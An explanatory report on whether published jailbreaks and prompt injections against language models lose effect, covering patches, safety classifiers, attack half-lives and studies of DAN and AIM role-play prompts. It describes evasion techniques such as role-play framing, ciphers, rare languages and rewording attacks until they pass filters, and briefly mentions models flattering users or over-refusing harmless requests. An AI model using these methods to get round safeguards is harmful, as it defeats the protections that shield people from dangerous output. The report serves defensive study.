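# Do published attacks on language models stop working? How attackers and defenders respond to each other

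## What it means for an attack to stop working

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text (a "token"). Their makers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or breaking into computers. People keep finding inputs that get past these refusals, and many of these attacks become public through research papers, social media and security reports. The maker can then change the model or the product around it, and attackers can change the attack. Whether the attack has "stopped working" depends on what counts as the attack. The exact text may fail while a reworded version succeeds, and a company may fix its own service while downloaded copies of a model remain unchanged.

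### Why a model is open to attack through its input

Most software can keep instructions and data apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, the developer's command to the database is an instruction and the name is data. In the 1990s attackers learned to type commands into such fields, a trick called SQL injection after the language databases use. Developers can now prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so the database cannot treat anything in the name field as a command.

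In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models don't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the model reads all arrive in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation.

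Training a model to refuse helps, but NIST describes two weaknesses in this training. The first, "competing objectives", arises because the model has also learned to follow its user's instructions. An attacker can frame a request, for example as role-play, so that following instructions conflicts with refusing. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because refusal training is narrower than the rest of the model's training. A model may understand a rare language or a simple cipher but have seen few examples of refusals in it.

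A **jailbreak** is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user. Some jailbreaks produce only one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, so developers fear it most.

In a **prompt injection**, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application. People often mix up the two terms, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained, and NIST calls some attacks by users themselves "direct prompt injection".

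The difference affects how a defender can respond. A request for a weapon recipe is suspicious whoever makes it, so a filter can look for the topic. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it.

### What a defender can change

For language models, a patch in the broad sense is any change a defender makes to stop a known attack. The change may be to the model, the filters around it, the list of people allowed to use it, or the product built on it.

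Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such patch for a browser in which a model clicks and types on the user's behalf. After OpenAI's automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections, the company trained the browser's model against them and released the new version to all users. The post does not give the time between discovery and release. Such training takes computing power and staff time, and NIST warns that a system optimised to withstand attacks may become less accurate.

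A safety classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that retraining a classifier on a few examples of an attack substantially reduced the success of that attack and its variants, while refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. By 30 June, less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had strong reason to hurry. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

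Such mistakes are the main drawback of classifiers. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and an attack that it lets through is a false negative. A stricter setting generally produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Running the classifier also costs money. The first version of Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers" added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The later version adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, which would still mean 5,000 refusals for every ten million harmless queries.

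Banning an account is quicker than either kind of retraining because it needs no new model. It removes one attacker, but the attack still works for anyone else who has the text and for the same person under another name. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. Providers can also limit how many queries each user may send or how much technical detail they return with an answer, which slows the search for new attacks. NIST notes that such limits can interfere with legitimate uses.

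Developers who redesign the product assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can achieve. OpenAI's browser asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and has a logged-out mode that keeps the model out of the user's accounts. David C recommends a stricter rule, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A model reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the developer would give the stranger.

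Such a change can take longer than a new filter because the developers of each application have to rebuild it. The product then does less or interrupts the user more often. But unlike filters and training, a hard limit on the model's privileges is guaranteed to hold even if nothing recognises the attack.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Most of these patches depend on the maker running the model. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through computers it controls. The company can replace the model or the filter there, and every user gets the replacement without doing anything.

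Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have, and it generally cannot monitor how they are used.

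Anyone with a copy of a model can also switch off any filter that came with it and remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that current ones typically fail across the range of possible modifications.

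A jailbreak for a downloaded model can keep working indefinitely, although an attacker who can remove the model's refusals has less use for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The company responsible for patching the closed model would not see them doing this.

### String, technique and class

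An attack may stop working at three levels: the string, the technique, and the class. The string is the exact text someone posted. The technique is the method that produces such texts, such as wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. The class is the weakness the method exploits, here the conflict between following instructions and refusing them.

Older security research shows why the levels need separate names. In a buffer overflow, an attacker gives a program more data than it has set aside memory for, and the excess can run as instructions. The blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) recalls that after the first famous paper on the subject, the contributions that mattered were fundamentally new ways of exploiting these flaws, rather than hundreds of further examples. These were new techniques within the same class. The post criticizes much jailbreak research for offering a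 slightly better attack on a weakness that everyone already knows.

A patch can block an attack's exact text while leaving the underlying technique much more effective. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbreak posted online succeeds in 80% of attempts. After the model's maker issues a patch, the exact text succeeds in 2% of attempts, but a reworded version that uses the same technique succeeds in 40%. The patch reduced the success rate by 97.5% for the original text but only by half for the technique. If attempts are independent, an attacker needed an average of 1.25 tries for one success before the patch, and now needs 50 with the old text or 2.5 with the reworded one. An attacker who can retry freely therefore loses little more than the time it took to reword the text. Other techniques that exploit the same weakness may work as well as they did before.

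The number a test reports depends on how the tester attacks. A tester who uses a static attack, replaying it unchanged whatever the defence, would find the 2%. With an adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns for the particular defence, the tester would find at least the 40%. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the static attacker shows every model the same pop-up, while the adaptive attacker sees how the model or its defence responded and revises the pop-up separately for each defence.

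Real gaps between the two can be as wide as the one in the invented example. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, though the 40 test cases were chosen because they were vulnerable.

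Rewording an attack can also make it less effective. Willison quotes an experiment in which researchers rewrote attack texts to look less like the format a model associates with a trusted speaker. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have taken the two versions to mean the same thing. So a technique may still work after a patch even if most of the texts it produces fail, but the attacker has to search for the ones that succeed.

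### Measuring decay with a half-life

The half-life of an attack is the time after which it has an even chance of no longer working. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on when an attacker gains by saving a jailbreak for later, expresses the idea as a formula. If h is the half-life and t the time elapsed, both in months, the chance that the attack still works is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

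| Months elapsed | Chance it still works, h = 2 | Chance it still works, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 94% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 25% |

The formula assumes a constant rate of decay, so an attack that works today has the same chance of failing in the coming month whether it is new or two years old. That chance is 29% with a half-life of two months and just under 6% with a half-life of twelve months. This assumption is reasonable when attacks stop working at random times, for example because another group happens to discover a secret attack and reports it.

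Many published attacks are most likely to fail when a patch is released, rather than at a steady rate, because publication tells the model's maker where to look. An attack may work fully until that day and hardly at all the day after. One patch can also stop a whole family of similar attacks, in which case ten failed jailbreaks are evidence of only one event. An attack that has survived several patches may exploit something hard to repair, so its age can be a sign that it will keep working. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a fix will take a long time.

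A half-life also requires a rule for what counts as working. The reworded attack in the invented example succeeds 40% of the time, so it has stopped working if the threshold is a 50% success rate but still works if the threshold is 10%. Estimates can also differ enormously depending on whether they track a specific string or its technique, so a half-life means little without both the level (string or technique) and the threshold.

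### Three expectations about publication

People who work on these attacks differ in what they expect publication to do. Their expectations can all be right about a single attack, at different levels or at different times.

The hopeful view is that publishing an attack leads to patches that make it succeed less often. A company cannot train a filter on an attack it has never seen. Anthropic cites a long-standing view in software security that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. If this carries over to language models, success rates should fall after publication and stay low even when attackers adapt.

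Others expect specific attack strings to stop working but the classes of attack to persist. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker can rephrase an attack endlessly. OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If this view is right, models should do better on static tests after each patch, while adaptive attacks keep succeeding, perhaps with more effort.

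The last expectation is that publication helps attackers most before the patch arrives, when anyone can copy the attack and nothing yet stops it. Anthropic's draft scale gives already public techniques its highest score for how easily an attacker can obtain them. In ordinary software, the danger can continue after the fix is released, because attackers sometimes work out an exploit from the patch and use it on machines whose owners have not yet updated. If language models follow the same pattern, the harm from a published attack should be concentrated in the days or weeks before a hosted model gets its patch, and for downloaded weights that period never ends.

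## Role-play prompts shared online since 2022, and old attacks tried on newer models

People began posting jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022. In the best known, users told the model to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who did not have to obey OpenAI's rules. This exploited the conflict between following a user's instructions and refusing harmful requests. Anyone could use the prompt by copying the text and adding a forbidden question. Because the posts were public and dated, researchers could later trace how the prompts spread and try them on newer models.

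### How "Do Anything Now" spread

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks. They labelled prompts by what they thought the prompts were for, so the label doesn't show whether a prompt worked.

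The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by how few edits it takes to turn one into another. They found 131 families of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger families.

The original DAN prompt first appears in the data on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. A month later, people were posting variants on other forums and on Discord. Families of prompts typically reached the prompt-sharing websites about three weeks after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 shared them over more than 100 days. The most active user, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

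Users of one family of prompts asked each other not to post them on public platforms, so that nobody would detect them. That family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

OpenAI was blocking the prompts during the same months, and users kept rewording them. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of the DAN prompt. The newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts, and the older ones succeeded less often. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having learned to recognise the older texts. That is plausible, but the paper compared different prompts rather than the same prompt on different dates, so the older versions may have been weaker from the start.

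Shen and colleagues found that the prompts also grew longer, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Longer prompts were not significantly more successful than short ones. The original DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because of OpenAI's patches.

### What the figure of 240 days measures

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest families. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, and asked each combination five times. On GPT-3.5, the average prompt got an answer 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%.

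The average makes the prompts look stronger than they were. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the same questions with no jailbreak, because the list included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often gave anyway. Questions about illegal activity are a better test. The model answered 5.3% of those without a jailbreak, 51.7% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the most effective one.

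Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure measures how long the text stayed in circulation, not how long the prompt kept working. The success rates come from copies of the two models that OpenAI froze in March 2023 and kept available to developers. A frozen copy gives the same results whenever someone tests it, so these rates cannot show how the prompts fared as OpenAI updated its models.

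The researchers tested that separately on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered. The last two columns cover 129 more prompts from smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | 55 widely shared prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
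| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates barely changed between the March and June versions. In the November version, 39 of the 55 widely shared prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. Most of the prompts therefore became largely ineffective with one update rather than gradually.

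The November version seems to have been reacting to the jailbreak text rather than to the question. It refused even when the researchers attached the failed prompts to a harmless arithmetic problem. It also answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before, so adding a famous jailbreak now made an answer less likely. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts without announcing it.

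They then tested whether crude automatic rewording would get past it. They translated prompts into Chinese and back, asked another model to paraphrase them, or added typing errors. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's success rate.

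Compared with March, the original texts had lost about 85% of their average success, while the best rewording method had lost about 43%. The patch weakened the technique, but it weakened the exact texts far more. Someone who reworded the texts by hand and learned from each refusal might have recovered more of the lost success than these automatic methods did.

Obscurity may also have helped a few prompts keep working. Three from the smaller families, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. Three prompts are too few to show that prompts last longer on private channels, but that would make sense if OpenAI was working from the texts that were easiest to find.

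### One role-play prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested AIM, a role-play prompt in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. They chose it because it had the most votes on a large jailbreak-sharing website. They put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without the prompt, and labelled every reply by hand. The table shows how often each version gave a direct answer.

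| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

The newer version of GPT-4 was safer than the older one, but the jailbreak worked about equally well on both versions of GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues found a similar result for the same two versions of GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 had become less likely to answer in general, so the result does not show that OpenAI had patched AIM in particular. The rate of direct answers fell by three quarters for plain questions and by three fifths for questions asked with AIM. The prompt made a direct answer almost four times as likely in March and six times as likely in June, so the attack had become more useful relative to asking plainly.

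GPT-4 had also become worse at following ordinary instructions. When Chen and colleagues told it not to apologise or describe itself as an AI model, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. A role-play jailbreak is a long list of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may drop out of character for reasons unrelated to safety. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of better refusals.

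### Old texts against freshly written ones

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested both fixed jailbreaks and ones written for each model on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in early 2024. The fixed ones included human-written prompts such as DAN and AIM. The others included those produced by automated methods such as PAIR, in which a second language model writes a jailbreak and revises it after each reply from the target.

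On 16 February 2024 OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one dated January 2024. The human-written prompts largely stopped working, as did most of those that disguise a request in a code or a rare language. PAIR and two similar methods, TAP and GPTFuzz, worked about as well as before. GPT-4 stayed on the same version during the test, and the attacks' results on it hardly changed.

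Even users of a hosted model do not always get a patch promptly. In February 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which resisted the DAN prompts, had been available for three months, but developers who requested GPT-3.5 without naming a version were still getting the June 2023 version. A jailbreak posted in January 2023 could have kept working in their applications for about thirteen months.

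The same contrast between old and fresh texts appears across generations of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. AIM succeeded on 13% of questions with Llama 2 and on none with Llama 3 or 3.1. LAA, an automated method that starts from a human-written prompt and adapts it to its target, succeeded on 88% with both Llama 2 and Llama 3 and on 55% with Llama 3.1. Testing only AIM would have wrongly suggested that Meta had solved the problem by Llama 3.

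Machine-written attacks can also become less effective once they are public. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of optimised suffixes, strings that a program searches for and adds to a request, fell to about 5% on GPT models after the suffixes were released, probably because of patches. So the advantage of automated methods is probably that they can write a new text for each target.

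### Newer versions that were easier to break

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested more models than the earlier studies, including dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama, and four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. For jailbreaks they used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, so their results are about techniques that adapt to the target rather than fixed strings.

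Newer did not reliably mean safer:

- **GPT-3.5:** the November 2023 version resisted jailbreaks best overall, and the January 2024 version that followed it was weaker.
- **GPT-4:** the January 2024 version did best against all three attacks. The April 2024 version that came next did worst of all against GPTFuzz.
- **GPT-4o:** the latest version tested, from November 2024, was generally the most resistant.
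- **Llama, smallest size:** Llama 2 did best against all three attacks, and the basic Llama 3 did worst against two of them.
- **Qwen:** the newest version was safer at the smallest size. At the middle size it was the best at refusing plain harmful questions but worse than earlier versions once the attacks began.

The GPT-3.5 result fits the two earlier studies of that model. New attacks broke the January 2024 version more easily than the November one, but *JailbreakRadar* found that old human-written prompts mostly failed on the January version. OpenAI seems to have kept blocking familiar prompts even as the model became less resistant to attacks in general.

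Liu and colleagues also found that the November version scored only 18.9% on a standard test of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, against 87.4% and 74.2% for the versions before and after it. It often failed to reply in the requested format. OpenAI had announced new systems for enforcing its usage policies at about that time, and the researchers suspect that these interfered with ordinary tasks.

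To test the idea, they trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. It became better at refusing, with and without a jailbreak, but worse on three ordinary language tests. This makes it harder to say why the DAN prompts failed in November 2023, because a model that is worse at following instructions will also be worse at following jailbreaks. A deliberate block is still the better explanation for most of the drop, since the model on which the prompts failed also refused a simple sum, and poor instruction-following would not explain that refusal.

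### A jailbreak that worked seven months after publication

In all these cases the maker was updating its models and apparently trying to stop jailbreaks. A published attack can also keep working because nobody has patched it. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to it. They then developed a stronger version, which got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tested.

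When the researchers reported this to the companies, several did not reply. Others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. People shared such prompts in Reddit's main group for ChatGPT jailbreaks, which had grown from about 13,000 members in 2023 to about 141,000.

*Dark LLMs* does not name the models or give success rates, so "still vulnerable" could mean anything from occasional to reliable success. It also does not show whether the companies had tried to fix the problem and failed. Their replies suggest that at least some had not considered it their responsibility to fix. Anthropic, by contrast, patched Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

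### Retests in 2026

*JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. It counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave concrete and complete help with the harmful request. Success generally fell as models got newer, most clearly within a single model family. This is the best evidence here for the hopeful view of publication, because it covers many methods and uses one strict standard.

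However, some of the low scores had another cause. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones only because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak and produced something useless, and the same limitation makes them less useful outside the test.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found no steady improvement in resistance to jailbreaks across three of Anthropic's models. An attacking model searched for jailbreaks without human help, using matched attacks on all three. Resistance improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. The models were also weak on different kinds of request. Successful attacks usually worked within their first one or two steps.

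The two results are compatible. A company can study the methods that *JailMeter* tried and train its models against them, whereas the red-team study looked for any attack that worked on the model being tested. The two studies also tested different companies' models, which could explain some of the difference.

### What a replay can and cannot measure

A replay tests the same attack text on a different model, so it measures whether that exact wording keeps working. If a year-old text still works, so does the technique behind it, but a failure doesn't show that the technique has stopped working. It may need only a few changed words, as it did with GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

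Famous prompts are also likely to fail whether or not the underlying technique still works. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), people gathered jailbreaks from Twitter, Reddit and Discord into test sets soon after the prompts appeared. A model's maker can train on the same prompts that outsiders later use to test it, so the model may do well on the test without having become much harder to attack.

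An old prompt may also fail on another company's product because it never worked there, not because it stopped working. *MasterKey* (2023) tried 85 existing prompts, many written with OpenAI's models in mind. They worked on ChatGPT but had little success on Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard, where most of them had never worked.

Even successive versions of one model can differ for reasons unrelated to any attack. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how readily the March, May and June 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade someone of a harmful view. The May version did so very often on extreme topics, against Google's own policy, and the June version did so much less. Someone who tried an old jailbreak on all three might have wrongly concluded that it had become stronger by May and that Google had patched it by June. Testing the same questions without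 the jailbreak, as both Shen's and Chen's teams did, helps to catch this mistake.

The choice of questions also affects the measured success rate. AIM succeeded on 31% of questions in Chen's test of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and on 62% in *JailbreakRadar*'s 2024 test of the same version. The second rate was higher because *JailbreakRadar* used easier questions. GPT-4 answered 38% of them with no jailbreak, compared with 5% of Chen's.

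An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the tester decides that it has succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks written in rarely used languages in two ways. A simple keyword check gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model judging the replies against a stricter standard gave 2.7%. If one team had used the keyword check in 2023 and another had used the stricter judge in 2026, the attacks would seem to have stopped working even if the model had not changed.

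A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that success rates could drop by as much as 30 percentage points when a prompt had to work more than once, though an attacker usually needs it to work only once. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests 100 times each, half of the requests eventually got a harmful answer by the stricter standard. A replay that tries each old prompt once can therefore record a failure for a prompt that would work if an attacker kept repeating it.

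## Retraining filters on newly reported attacks

OpenAI never explained how its November 2023 update stopped most of the famous role-play prompts, but other defenders have described in detail how they retrain a safety classifier. The classifier is much smaller than the model it protects, and one company now retrains its own in about a day. The benefit depends on how well each update blocks attacks other than the reported ones, and on how many harmful answers attackers get before the update.

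### From a report to an updated filter

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the process at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a filter for other businesses' chatbots. Since April 2026 Sangfor has automated most of the steps:

1. Staff collect new techniques from customers, their own red team, research papers and security forums. For each one they write a description and supply at least 30 examples.
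2. Language models work out what the examples have in common and apply the same disguise to other requests, both harmful and harmless. This produces about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless.
3. Another automated step checks the labels and finds the examples that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about. It keeps all of those and some of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new filter on these examples together with those kept from earlier updates.
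5. The new filter goes into service if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls both when the filter misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests.

The harmless examples train the filter not to treat an unusual style by itself as a sign of harm. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but blocked 67% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

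Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a rarely used language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language. The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time an attack circulates before anyone at Sangfor notices it.

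The updates also helped the filter against other people's versions of the same technique. After Sangfor retrained it on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, its score on a separately published attack of that kind rose from 75 to 94. The updates helped much less with other techniques. The filter's score on requests disguised as mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69 over five updates for other threats, then reached 97 after an update for that disguise. A defender who works this way has to patch each technique separately, after someone has found it.

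### How far one example goes

The idea of generating variants from a few reported attacks goes back to at least 2024, when *Rapid Response* gave a defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, and the defender retrained a classifier on them.

The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for altered versions. For a strategy that hides requests in code, for instance, the defender's example used a simple letter-substitution cipher or the numbers computers use for letters, and the altered version used Morse code. These factors would reduce a 48% success rate to 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively.

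The variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the reported examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when they included all the variants. They also tried filters that search for fixed patterns of text. These worked well against attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect against altered ones, as one would expect of filters that match specific text.

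The 15-fold reduction probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the attacks were static. *Rapid Response* warns that attackers who know the method might design attacks to evade it.

Companies have since adopted this approach. In May 2025 Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its Constitutional Classifiers, a bug bounty and monitoring. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to keep improving its defences as they did. It retrained the classifier for Fable 5 in this way in June 2026.

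Newer systems also automate the search for attacks to train on. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new jailbreak research and records the published strategies. When its input filter misses a jailbreak but its output filter catches the model's response, it saves the prompt for a later update.

### A filter that labels its own training data

Without updates, a filter gradually misses more attacks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

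People could label new prompts every week for retraining, but this is expensive. Malware detectors have the same problem, and *Trident* (2026) notes that their makers usually pay for expert labels. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method, self-labelling. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests. The researchers added the prompts to the training data with those labels, right or wrong, and trained the next week's detector on the expanded data.

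With the detector set to block 0.1% of harmless queries, the unchanged version missed 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-labelling version missed 0.3%, the same as one retrained every week on correct labels.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only when attacks change slowly. If this week's jailbreaks are slight rewordings of last week's, the detector still recognises them, and training on them helps it recognise prompts a little further from the originals. But the detector may label an entirely new kind of jailbreak "harmless", and the next detector, trained on that label, learns to let it through.

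The detector also needs a good start. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught when it blocked 1% of harmless queries.

| Data that people labelled at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

After only one week of human labels, retraining the detector on its own labels worked slightly worse than not retraining it, presumably because it was learning from its own mistakes.

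The way the dataset was built probably made slow change more likely. Piet and colleagues created about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 texts on a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. Each text therefore appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful question each time. Much of the change over the ten months is in which of these texts people were using, and a text the detector was trained on will appear again later.

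Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design prompts to get past it. An attacker who did know could try different wordings until one got through. Self-labelling would then make the problem worse by recording the successful wording as harmless. Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat before retraining, partly to stop attackers from corrupting the training data in this way.

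The detector did badly on attacks unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated methods: GCG, which searches for optimised suffixes, and AutoDAN. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did.

To find such attacks, they built a second system that tests a prompt's effect on the model instead of its wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the model gives harmful answers to at least five of them, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. However, it acts only after the model has answered once, and it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the retrained detector did. It would be most useful for finding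 new attacks that people could then check and add to the training data.

### Ten published attacks against six filters

Filters sometimes catch unfamiliar attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published jailbreak methods against six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every method.

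The table gives their results on plain requests and on the automated method TAP. The last column counts the prompts that got past the filter, even if GPT-4o then refused to help.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | TAP prompts for GPT-4o let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 35% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% |
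| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 63% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 21% |
| OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 2% |

PromptGuard stopped every TAP prompt, but it also blocked every harmless request, so its success is little evidence that it can detect jailbreaks. Counting an attack as caught when "at least one filter" detects it is also an easier standard than a real product has to meet. A company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming, and if it runs all six, it gets the false positives of all six.

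The result for o3 is better evidence that filters can stop these attacks, because o3 usually let through less than 5% of the prompts, whichever method had produced them. But each check took about seven seconds and cost about one cent, which is a lot for a service with millions of users. Its 14% false positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the harmless requests in the test were deliberately close to harmful ones. One of the harmless requests was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved.

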